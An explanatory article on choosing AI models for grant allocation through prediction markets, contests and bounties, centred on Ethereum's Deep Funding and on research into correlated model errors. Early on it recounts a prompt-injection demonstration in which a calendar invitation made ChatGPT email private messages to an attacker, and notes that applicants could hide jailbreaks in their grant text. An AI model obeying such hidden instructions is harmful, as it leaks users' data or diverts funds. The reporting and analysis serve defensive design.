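# Using markets, contests and bounties to choose the AI model that makes public decisions

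## The proposal: many AI models and one human jury

Competitive selection of AI models is a proposed way of making public decisions. A fund or public body lets anyone enter a model, rather than appointing one AI system itself, and has every model answer every case. A jury of a few trusted people judges a small sample of the cases, and the models that came closest to the jury's judgments decide the rest. The idea developed from 2024 onwards around Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose backers give grants to the teams that maintain its software. It borrows from prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and from the scored contests that machine-learning researchers use to compare models.

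The proposal is meant for allocative decisions, which divide a limited resource such as grant money among claimants. There can be too many claimants for a panel of experts to assess. Deep Funding, the Ethereum programme that first tried the method, asked entrants on its website, *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, for 15,000 weights, each one the share of credit that a piece of software deserves. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report by the programme's operators, argues that grant committees also concentrate control and cannot keep up when money goes out often. Funding by popular support can handle many claimants, but it can give similar amounts to projects that deserve different ones. *Deep Funding*, a 2025 design paper by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, cites a round in which an analytics dashboard called Grow the Pie received as much as Protocol Guild, which covers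 all the client programs that keep Ethereum running.

Labour is no longer the obstacle. Allan Niemerg, who built the jury's current software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that he had a small language model check 13,099 pairs of programs to see whether one really used the other. The job took hours and cost 10 to 15 dollars. The harder problem is deciding which AI should do the dividing, and why anyone should accept its answers.

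### Buterin's argument

On 13 September 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin posted a warning against the simplest approach, which is to pick one model and let it hand out the money. He was responding to a security demonstration described in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. Eito Miyamura, head of EdisonWatch, had shown that an attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation. When the victim asked ChatGPT for help with the day ahead, it read the invitation, followed the instructions and sent private emails to the attacker.

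Buterin saw the same weakness in using AI to award grants. Applicants write the text that the AI reads, and *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (Richardson, 2025) quotes his warning that they will fill it with "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'". A jailbreak is text that gets a model to drop its restrictions. Buterin proposed an open market instead, in which outsiders contribute models, anyone can trigger a spot check of a model's answers, and a human jury rules on the results. He called this "inherently more robust" than building in a single model because the fund always has several different models available, and because both model builders and outside speculators stand to gain by spotting a hijacked model quickly.

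The weakness in this argument about incentives is that variety among models protects the fund only if the models fail in different ways. If one hidden sentence fools most of them, ten models are little safer than one. According to CryptoSlate, Buterin said in a separate post that language models would assist the jurors, so the jury may not be fully independent either.

Buterin had worked out most of the mechanism ten months earlier, in a November 2024 essay on what he called "info finance". The method is to "start from a fact that you want to know", as Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* quotes him, and then to design a market that elicits that fact from traders. The 2025 proposal builds directly on one passage of the essay, *From prediction markets to info finance*. The passage considers a community that trusts some way of judging cases, but finds it slow and expensive. For every decision,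 an organiser opens a small subsidised market on what the judges would say. In 99.99 percent of cases nobody asks the judges, so the market's answer stands and the organiser can return the bets. In the remaining 0.01 percent, which the organiser picks at random or because trading was heavy, the judges rule, and bettors win or lose by the ruling. Since nobody knows in advance which cases will reach the judges, bettors have an incentive to forecast all of them well. Buterin credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson and calls the result distilled human judgment. The term now also covers contests in which models predict what a jury would say and organisers score them on the few cases it does judge.

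The percentages in the essay are illustrative. A fund that applied them literally to 15,000 weights would consult its jury once or twice. A more important difference is who starts a check. When checks are random, every answer is equally likely to be checked. In the 2025 version anyone can call for a check, so a faulty answer is checked only if somebody notices the fault and takes the trouble to act.

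Distilled human judgment also differs from Hanson's better-known proposal, futarchy, which Buterin had written about in 2014. Under futarchy, people vote on goals and use decision markets to choose policies. A decision market is a set of markets on how some measure will turn out under each option, and the option with the best forecast is chosen. Traders there forecast what will happen in the world, while under distilled human judgment they forecast only what a jury would say. The result can therefore be no better than the jury's judgment, except where averaging many forecasts reduces the jury's random errors.

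### How Deep Funding divides money

In December 2024 Buterin followed the essay with a post on Deep Funding, a programme to try the idea with real money. Its slogan was that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel.

Deep Funding divides money among software repositories, the online folders in which projects keep their code. Nearly every program relies on other programs, its dependencies, and the people who maintain those are often obscure and unpaid. The programme therefore splits the money in three steps. It first divides the sum among Ethereum's core projects by weight. It then gives each core project an "originality" score, the fraction of its share that it keeps for its own work. The rest goes to the project's dependencies, again by weight. In an example from the operators' status report, the pot is 350,000 dollars, so a project with a weight of 0.1 gets 35,000 dollars.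 If its originality is 0.8, it keeps 28,000 and its dependencies share 7,000.

Jurors compare core projects in pairs rather than setting their weights directly. The original software showed them two repositories and asked which had been more valuable to Ethereum, and by what multiple. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) explains that it used pairs because most experts can compare two projects, but few people could write down sensible weights for dozens at once. The newer software that Niemerg built keeps the pairs for core projects but asks jurors for originality scores directly. It also shows maintainers a table of suggested weights for their own project's dependencies, which they can correct.

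The organisers then convert the jurors' comparisons into shares of the money. Suppose jurors say that A is worth twice B, that B is worth three times C, and that A is worth four times C. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two make A worth six times C. The organisers therefore look for the weights that best fit all the answers. In the simplest version, they choose the weights *w* that minimise the sum of (ln *w*ᵢ − ln *w*ⱼ − ln *r*ᵢⱼ)², where *r*ᵢⱼ is the multiple a juror gave for project *i* over project *j*. With logarithms, overstating a multiple by a factor of two counts as much as understating it by a factor of two. In this example, A gets about 56 percent of the money, B 32 percent and C 12 percent. A's share is about 4.6 times C's, between the four that a juror stated and the six that the other answers imply.

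The same formula can score a model. The organisers take the ratio between the weights the model gave to A and B, compare it with the juror's multiple, and penalise the gap. In 2025 the contest used squared errors, while the market used the Huber loss, which treats small gaps the same way but penalises very large ones less. Under the Huber loss, one repository, the archive of proposed Ethereum standards, received 30 percent of the total weight. David Gasquez, an entrant, cites this in his notes *Deep Funding* as an example of a weight on a scale that jurors did not find reasonable. The choice of penalty matters a good deal, so whoever picks the formula has some of the power to allocate.

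### Markets, contests and bounties

A fund that wants good models can reward them through a market, a contest or a bounty.

In a market, model builders and other traders stake money on their answers. They typically trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60 percent. Someone with good reason to think the true figure is 90 percent can buy at 60 cents and expect to make 30 cents on each contract, and buying pushes the price up. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues from this that markets are accurate, because if a market were reliably worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting on that expert's opinion. Deep Funding's contracts pay out according to the share that the jury's judgments give a project. When the operators wrote their status report, the market price for Foundry, a toolkit for programmers,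 implied a share of 3.3 percent, which would be worth 11,550 dollars out of 350,000 before any split with its dependencies. Some of these markets are conditional, which here means they pay out only if the jury judges the case.

In a small market, a trader may find no one to trade with. An automated market maker is a program that solves this by always quoting a price at which it will trade. Suppose the program holds 100 UP tokens, which pay a dollar if the jury prefers project A, and 100 DOWN tokens, which pay a dollar if it does not. With equal stocks, it quotes 50 cents for each. A trader spends 25 dollars on UP. The program turns the money into 25 new tokens of each kind, then gives the trader UP tokens until its two stocks again multiply to 10,000. The program now has 80 UP and 125 DOWN, the trader has 45 UP, and the price of UP has risen to 61 cents. If the program had started with 1,000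 of each token, the same 25 dollars would have moved the price only to 51 cents. The money used to stock the program is the market's liquidity, and whoever supplies it determines, perhaps without meaning to, how much a given trader's opinion affects the price.

Entrants in a contest don't need to stake anything. The organiser scores every entry against the jury and gives the best one a prize, the power to make the decision, or both. Contests are quick to run. In early 2025 Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software, asked for forecasts of how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. It received 11 models in 36 hours, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*.

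The proposal then depends on the scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting honestly. For example, a builder might think there is a 70 percent chance that the jury will prefer A to B. If the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the jury prefers A and 0 if it prefers B, reporting 70 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and reporting 100 percent gives 0.30, so the builder does better by being honest. If the penalty is the difference without squaring, the honest report gives an expected penalty of 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so a sensible builder would report 100 percent.

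Even under a proper rule, the wrong entry can win if the jury has judged few cases. If 1,024 entrants guess the results of ten comparisons by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all ten right and top the table, then get about five of the next ten. This is called overfitting, which means doing better on the cases used for scoring than on new ones. A careful builder can also overfit gradually by repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its published score. In the later Deep Funding contest, one entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* kept lowering a single setting because every step improved the score, until one repository, for the programming language Solidity, held about 37 percent of all the weight. The jury may value Solidity that highly, but the score is weak evidence of this because the entrant had already tuned the model to it.

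The usual remedy is held-out data, jury judgments that the organisers keep from model builders and use only for the final ranking. In the 2025 contest, the organisers used 407 of the 628 judgments for training and for the public leaderboard, which entrants could watch as they worked, and held out the other 221.

Held-out data cannot fix a related problem known as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. If a fund rewarded projects for the number of stars users give them on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, projects would soon start buying stars. In this proposal, the measure is agreement with the jury. If jurors favour famous names, a model that has learned to do the same will do well on both old and new judgments, and the fund will have automated the jurors' bias.

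A bounty pays someone for finding a fault. Software companies use bounties to learn of security holes, and a fund could likewise pay anyone who shows that a model's answer is wrong. Deep Funding has only a loosely similar mechanism. In the design by Yeung and colleagues, a person who thinks a weight is wrong can trade against it or pay to have the jury evaluate it. They expect few people to pay, and rely on the threat of a jury evaluation to discourage manipulation. Unlike a bounty hunter, the challenger has to pay, so they need some other way to profit from finding a fault.

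### From the trial run to the GG24 round

Jurors began comparing projects on 24 December 2024, and *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* records that 51 of them had cast 611 votes by 31 March 2025. The call for models ran from 10 February to 10 May 2025. It covered 34 core projects with more than 5,000 dependencies, and offered $170,000 to the repositories and $50,000 to winning models and other contributions to the contest.

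The earlier round, which the organisers now call the trial run, was smaller and covered 45 repositories. Its contest ran on a platform called Pond, closed on 6 October 2025 and drew 30 entries. A prediction market on the same repositories ran alongside it on Seer, another platform, where participants put up more than 10,000 dollars. The jury made about 650 comparisons by Niemerg's count and 700 by the operators'. The operators write that funds were divided among the repositories according to the winning entry's predictions, but in the same report they call the following round the first to distribute money this way.

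The following round was part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24). The Ethereum Foundation and Gitcoin put up $350,000 for 98 repositories. Of these, 44 carried over from the trial. The model that won the trial contest picked 80 more from a list of 201 candidates. The operators cut that group to 53 by removing repositories that were inactive or were not infrastructure, then added their own project's repository. The winning model also supplied the market's opening prices, and the market's final prices were to set each project's share of the money.

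People kept control in several ways. Niemerg's new jury software opened to the public in December 2025, and the operators later tallied about 500 judgments from 50 evaluators. But a committee of three decides which judgments count. According to Gitcoin's page for the round, the operators can also override the market with their own judgment if they suspect manipulation. They planned to settle the bets and finalize the shares when Gitcoin's next round, GG25, ended.

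Over these rounds the programme also changed what it was choosing. The early plan was to find the most accurate entries and combine them, but the trial contest picked a single winner, and the GG24 market in effect weights many opinions by the money behind them. In most cases builders uploaded a table of weights rather than a working model, and nothing required them to produce it with AI. The GG24 entrant who kept lowering one setting, for example, had scored all 98 repositories by hand.

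A fund that buys a table gets answers for the projects on its list but not for next year's applicants, which is one reason the operators want builders to submit reusable bots. One advantage of a table is that applicants can't change its answers with hidden instructions once a builder has uploaded it. For the same reason, a round decided by tables barely tests Buterin's September 2025 claim that an open field of models will resist applicants who tailor their writing to the models.

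## The case for letting a market choose

Devansh Mehta, Clément Lesaege and Elizabeth Yeung, who designed Deep Funding's market, want a single Ethereum address to which anyone can send money, with a market deciding how much each project gets. They hope people will accept the result, and *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* compares this to an election, in which citizens who dislike the winner usually still accept the outcome.

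The operators' main complaint about existing methods is that nobody loses money for being wrong. Gitcoin has mostly used quadratic funding, in which a matching pool tops up small donations and favours projects with many supporters. Donors, they say, have no financial reason to pick good projects. In a market, a trader who overrates a project loses money to traders who rate it more accurately. Hanson's futarchy rests on the same reasoning. Buterin also favoured a market for its variety of models, or "real-time model diversity", as ForkLog quotes him. In his info finance essay, excerpted by Marginal Revolution, he treats the forecast as a public good, because bettors produce it and everybody else can read it.

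### How the tokens work

In the design by Yeung and colleagues, every core project has its own token, which pays a fraction of a dollar equal to the share of credit that the jury eventually gives the project. If the jury gives 5 percent to go-ethereum, a program that many computers on the network run, each go-ethereum token pays five cents. The shares add up to 100 percent, so a full set, with one token for each project, pays one dollar whatever the jury decides. Traders can therefore swap a dollar for a full set, or the reverse, at any time.

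This keeps the prices consistent with each other. If they add up to $1.05, a trader can buy a full set for a dollar, sell the tokens separately and keep five cents, which pushes prices down. If they add up to 95 cents, the trader does the reverse. Full sets also let people bet against a project. Someone who thinks Foundry is overrated but has no opinion about the other projects can buy a full set and sell the Foundry token.

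Originality scores need a different token because the jury will judge only some of the projects. A dollar buys a full set, with one "if judged" token for each project. If the jury judges ten projects, their tokens pay ten cents each and the others pay nothing, so a full set is again worth a dollar. A trader can split an if-judged token into an UP token and a DOWN token, which divide its payout according to the project's originality score. If one of the ten judged projects scores 0.8, its UP token pays eight cents and its DOWN token pays two.

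Suppose UP costs 0.6 of an if-judged token and a trader expects a score of 0.8. The trader swaps one if-judged token for 1.67 UP tokens. If the jury gives 0.8, these pay 13.3 cents instead of the ten cents the if-judged token would have paid. If the jury never judges the project, the UP tokens pay nothing, but the if-judged token would have paid nothing too. A trader who bets on a project that the jury ignores therefore wastes only the effort of forming an opinion. Yeung and colleagues compare traders to students who have to study every topic because any might come up in the exam.

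The comparison works only if traders can't guess which projects will be evaluated. The paper's algebra assumes that the organisers choose projects at random, but the paper also proposes choosing those whose prices are volatile or whose evaluation somebody has paid for. Traders would then benefit from studying the projects that people are arguing about, and might neglect those whose prices are stable but wrong.

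The tokens for dependencies combine the two designs. They pay a share of one core project's credit, but only if the jury judges that project's dependencies. The fund multiplies three prices to find a dependency's share of the money, so a modest error in one price can change that share a lot. For example, if go-ethereum's originality trades at 0.8 when the right score is 0.9, each of its dependencies gets twice what it should.

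### What the market can correct in the jury

A jury scores the projects, but the money is divided by market prices. Yeung and colleagues argue that the prices can be better than the scores, because the market acts as a "denoisifier". A small jury's score for a project is roughly *w* + *b* + *e*, where *w* is the share the project deserves, *b* is the jurors' bias and *e* is random error. Traders can't predict the random error, so it shouldn't affect what they pay. If a project deserves 4 percent, one jury might give it 2 percent and another 6. A trader who doesn't know which jury will sit should pay about four cents, which is closer to the truth than either score.

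Bias is harder to remove. If jurors tend to add a percentage point to famous projects, and traders know it, a famous project that deserves 4 percent will trade at 5 cents. The price settles at *w* only if traders can't predict the bias. Yeung and colleagues suggest choosing the jurors late or keeping their names secret during trading.

That would hide the quirks of particular jurors, but builders can still use the judgments that the organisers published after the trial run to learn the tastes that most Ethereum developers share. The market is therefore likely to remove much of the luck in picking a small jury, but to keep any prejudice that jurors have in common.

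Even the first benefit depends on whether the fund uses market prices or the jury's scores. The design paper allows the jury's scores to override prices for the projects the jury has judged, which would bring back the random error for those projects. The GG24 operators planned to use market prices for every project.

### Betting as a way of weighting models

A market also needs some way to give better models more influence. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) describes how this could happen. It assumes that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a contract costs *m* and a trader thinks the event has a higher probability *p*, the trader stakes a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth. When everyone does this, the price at which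 the bets balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose two models have 100 dollars each. Model A gives an event a probability of 0.8 and model B gives it 0.5, so the price is 65 cents. A stakes 42.86 dollars, which buys 65.9 contracts that each pay a dollar if the event happens. B stakes 23.08 dollars on the same number of contracts that pay if it doesn't, at 35 cents each. If the event happens, A ends up with 123.08 dollars and B with 76.92, so A's share of the money rises from 0.5 to 0.615.

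Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, gives the same numbers. Someone who started out thinking the two models were equally likely to be right would now give A a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65 = 0.615. If each model repeated its forecast for the next event, the price would be 68 cents, because A's forecast now has more weight. Nobody has had to inspect either model or decide which one to trust.

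Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the market's forecasts can be than the best trader's. Each forecast's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any series of events, the market's total penalty can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's share of the money at the start. This is because a trader who beat the market by more would end up with more money than the market contains. With ten equally rich traders, the limit is 2.3. That is negligible over a thousand questions, but over ten it is a third of the penalty for answering "50 percent" every time.

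A market selects between models faster when their forecasts differ more. If model A assigns a probability of 0.8 and model B assigns 0.5 on ten similar questions, and the event happens eight times, A ends up with 87 percent of the money. If B had assigned 0.75, A would have only 52 percent after ten questions, and 67 percent after a hundred if the event kept happening at the same rate. A market is good at eliminating bad models, but it needs many judgments to pick the best of several good ones.

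Deep Funding gets little of this benefit within a single round, because wealth moves between traders only when the operators settle the bets. In GG24, that was to happen at the end. Until then, a model's influence depends on the money its backers bring, including anything they won in the trial run.

Seer, which hosts the market, gives trading credits to skilled builders who lack money. Ten builders received a subsidy in the trial run, and five made a profit while three made a small loss. Under the terms for GG24, builders keep any profit and, after a loss, return only what is left. The subsidy gives good models more weight at the start, but a builder who doesn't bear the losses has a reason to bet more than the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor can end up richer than someone who forecasts better but bets badly.

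#### When markets select the accurate

According to the market selection hypothesis in economics, traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to traders with right ones, who then determine prices. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of this for complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome. If traders are equally patient, such a market favours those who learn by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start. Blume and Easley also show that the hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets.

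Deep Funding's market is incomplete. One trader may be sure that the jury will give a project 5 percent, while another expects either 2 percent or 8 percent with equal probability. The token is worth five cents on average to both, and no separate bet rewards the second trader for being right about the spread. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect better models to gain influence in this market, but doesn't guarantee it.

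Where selection does work, it can be severe. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies markets in which the traders are learning algorithms. An algorithm keeps a lasting share of the wealth only if its total shortfall against every competitor stays below some fixed amount, so falling behind ever more slowly isn't enough. A Bayesian learner will drive out a more cautious algorithm that performs almost as well if the right theory is among the Bayesian's candidates, but will itself be driven out if that theory is missing, even when the nearest candidate is only slightly wrong.

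Buterin's argument relies on having several models available, but the better a market is at selecting, the more it concentrates influence in one model, and the more an applicant gains by learning to fool that model. Suppose the leading model has 99 percent of the money, and an applicant's hidden text makes it answer 0.9 where a rival that isn't fooled answers 0.1. The price will be about 0.89. Three settled judgments against the leader would give the rival most of the money, but the fund may have paid the applicant by then. Outsiders who notice the problem earlier can push the price down with new money, so the fund's protection depends on there being such outsiders with enough to spend.

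### Why the organisers turned to a market in 2025

The organisers' reasons for moving from a contest towards a market were mostly practical. The first that Yeung and colleagues discuss is duplicate entries. In a contest, a builder can submit ten versions of a model and collect the prize for whichever happens to match the jury. A market requires a separate stake for each version, and bets that contradict each other largely cancel out. This is a real advantage even if traders don't follow the Kelly rule.

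A market also lets people specialise. The contest required a weight for every repository, so an expert on compilers had to guess about everything else. In the market, the expert can bet on compilers alone. Kleros, a dispute-resolution service that Lesaege co-founded, ran a similar experiment. *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a market on one judge's opinion of 16 films, and proposes using the method to value property without appraising every building.

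The remaining reasons are about upkeep. Yeung and colleagues want a market that reopens automatically in regular rounds, so that prices keep up with changes in the software and the organisers rarely have to step in. Payouts would come from other traders and the market's liquidity rather than a prize fund. Anyone could propose a new project by posting a bond, which they would lose if the project did not rank in the top 128.

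So far the market has not been cheap or easy to run. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the operators rate the method's overhead as high, because it ties up capital and needs subsidies and prizes to attract builders. The trial market used about $44,000 of liquidity and recovered $38,000. The operators count the other $6,000 as the cost of the information, provided that trading moved prices closer to the jury's scores.

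They still planned another contest on Pond to find builders who deserved trading credits. The earlier *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* had recommended running a market alongside a model contest, partly because the market gives another independent signal to compare with the models' predictions.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Averaging many opinions works well when people make different mistakes. In ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants. Buterin's argument depends on AI models varying in the same way, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they vary much less than people do.

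Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The rate would have been 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A competition that rewards accuracy may therefore select models that make the same mistakes.

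Kim and colleagues' other test is closer to awarding grants. They had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak, so not all of the difference is error. But if one model rates a project unfairly low, the others may well do the same.

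*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a market in which ten copies of a small Llama model traded. The questions had two possible answers and were chosen to mislead people with common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *N* traders whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent traders, so these ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. Using 40 copies made no real difference.

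Across four model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models were small and the questions were designed to mislead, so these numbers may not carry over to Deep Funding, but counting traders probably still overstates the number of independent opinions there. If ten builders stake money on the same underlying model, they look like ten opinions, and the market will weight that model by their combined money.

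Larger models show a similar pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and found that their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The equivalent figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Those models are now old, and the correlation overstates how much of their reasoning they share, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

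Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce the errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the shared rate is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families reduced *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activity, shared errors rose slightly.

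By the formula, two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims would both accept 4 percent of them if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.36, that shared rate is 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. In this example, making the models more accurate reduces shared errors more than making them more varied.

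There are also cases that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, though that is only 17 problems. No system that chooses among the models' answers could get those right. A market in which only models trade has a similar limit. Its price is a weighted average of their opinions, which lies between the lowest and the highest, so a project that every model overvalues will be overpriced.

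These findings are less of a problem if the market is used to select a model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A majority vote gives weaker models the same weight as stronger ones, whereas a market could shift money towards the best model as the jury's judgments came in. The case for a market of models is therefore stronger if it rests on finding the good ones than if it rests on combining the answers of many.

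Some variety among models is still worth having. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions about world events. The best mixture used four of the models. Grok 4 was only third best by itself, but removing it hurt the mixture most because its forecasts were the least like the others'. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best mixture on the same questions they used to score it, so the benefit of mixing models is probably smaller than it looks.

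All of these studies measure ordinary mistakes, not the deliberate hijacking that worried Buterin. An attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works on several models. Low correlation between the models' mistakes on ordinary questions would not rule out the same attack working on several of them.

People are a more promising source of variety. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on questions from heavily traded markets, a blend weighted about one-third to AI forecasts and two-thirds to the market price beat either alone. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of the market's. But low correlation was not enough, since the model least correlated with the market, Intellect-3, did poorly on the most uncertain questions. Deep Funding's market is open to people who know the software and can recognise when the models are wrong,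 but Yeung and colleagues expect most of its traders to be AIs.

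## The case for a scored contest

A contest is open to builders without capital. In Deep Funding's market, a student with an excellent model but no savings has little influence unless Seer gives her trading credits. Yeung and colleagues direct builders without money to the contest on Pond. Timing also matters less in a contest, because all entrants face the same deadline. Gasquez worries in his notes that good modellers may stay out of the market because entering early pays better than having a good model. The first trader takes the profit from the obvious errors, so someone who brings a better model a week later has less to gain.

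Contest results are also easier to compare than traders' profits. Traders choose what to bet on and how much, so their profits depend on timing and willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. In a contest, every entrant answers the same cases, and the organiser scores the answers with a formula announced beforehand. After the trial run, Deep Funding's operators published 628 of the jury's judgments, so anyone can check how well a set of weights fits them.

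The organiser also controls the test and can fix its flaws. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, found that some bot builders had spotted a flaw in how it scored questions about quantities such as aircraft deliveries. The scoring treated the answer as a continuous number, so a bot could raise its score without any forecasting skill by putting all its probability on whole numbers. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage. A market operator who found a similar flaw after people had bet would have to take money from somebody to fix it.

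Public agencies already use top contest entries. *Life beyond the leaderboard* describes a contest to forecast disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, later put a combination of the top two models into service. NASA ran the second-placed program from another contest on a small satellite. The paper's author, Lipstein, co-founded DrivenData, which runs these contests, so he has reason to pick successes. In both cases, agency staff decided what to do with the results, and they could check the models against measurements or labelled images, whereas a grant fund has only a jury's opinion to check against.

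### Two contests over grant money

Gitcoin's GG23 challenge tested whether models could predict how a funding round would turn out. Builders had 36 hours, from the close of applications at the end of 31 March 2025 until donations opened at noon on 2 April. The top three received $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, provided they explained their methods. Gitcoin scored entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, Gasquez won with 0.016, the next two entries scored 0.0173 and 0.018, and the last of the 11 scored 0.034. Pond's chief technology officer at the time estimated that random guessing would score roughly 0.04. The winning models relied mostly on the number of contributors to a project, the amount each had given in past rounds, and what people said about the project online.

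The best models clearly beat guesswork, but copying each project's share from the previous round might have beaten it too, and Gitcoin reported no such comparison. The top three models' scores were also so close that a single round gives little reason to prefer the first to the third.

The models predicted the round's actual payouts, whether or not the projects deserved them. Gitcoin sees this as a way to catch fraud, because operators can look for fake donors when a project receives far more than the models predicted. The models could also estimate what a project would have received in a round it never entered. One forum member replied that he had seen no demand for simulated rounds, and asked how small the error would have to be before anyone wanted one. He was told that an error can be useful, since a model might rightly give less to a project that is popular but ineffective. But if the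 round can be wrong when it differs from a model, a low error no longer shows that the model is good. Gitcoin also had no settled rule to stop operators from choosing whichever list favoured their associates.

In the trial run, models had to predict the jury's judgments instead of the payout. The contest offered $30,000 for models and another $20,000 to people who improved its design, according to its forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. To win anything, entrants had to publish a write-up, but they could wait until submissions closed so that rivals couldn't copy them. Entrants earned extra credit for open code.

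The entries were probably more varied than a committee would have commissioned. One entrant had nine language models stand in for the jury and collected 612 comparisons from them, about as many as the human jurors had made. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin used no outside data and computed the 45 weights that best fitted the published judgments. Another team joined with about five hours left, tried much the same thing and was surprised to rank first on the public leaderboard. Its members knew they had overfitted, so its lead was weak evidence of how they would do on held-out data.

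The operators later used the winning model to choose candidates for the GG24 round and to set the market's opening prices, although the contest had tested it only on comparisons among the original 45 repositories. Choosing candidates was probably the riskier use. Traders can correct a bad opening price, but the 121 repositories the model rejected never reached the market, so nobody could profit by showing that it had undervalued them.

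### How well a good contest can rank models

Metaculus runs the most careful ranking of forecasting models so far. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI bots forecast events such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. The season drew 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, who competed for $50,000. Metaculus opened a question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the other 297. Seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, which is good evidence that a contest can find talented developers who lack capital.

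Metaculus scores a bot on each question using the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, compared with the other bots' forecasts. A score of zero is average. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score across all questions, so a bot can't win by answering a few questions and getting lucky.

Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of ten bots. It chose the bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 couldn't affect the selection. Each question was scored as 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That average is equivalent to the bots giving about 59 percent to an outcome that the professionals gave 60 percent. In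 the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, equivalent to the bots giving about 49 percent to the same outcome.

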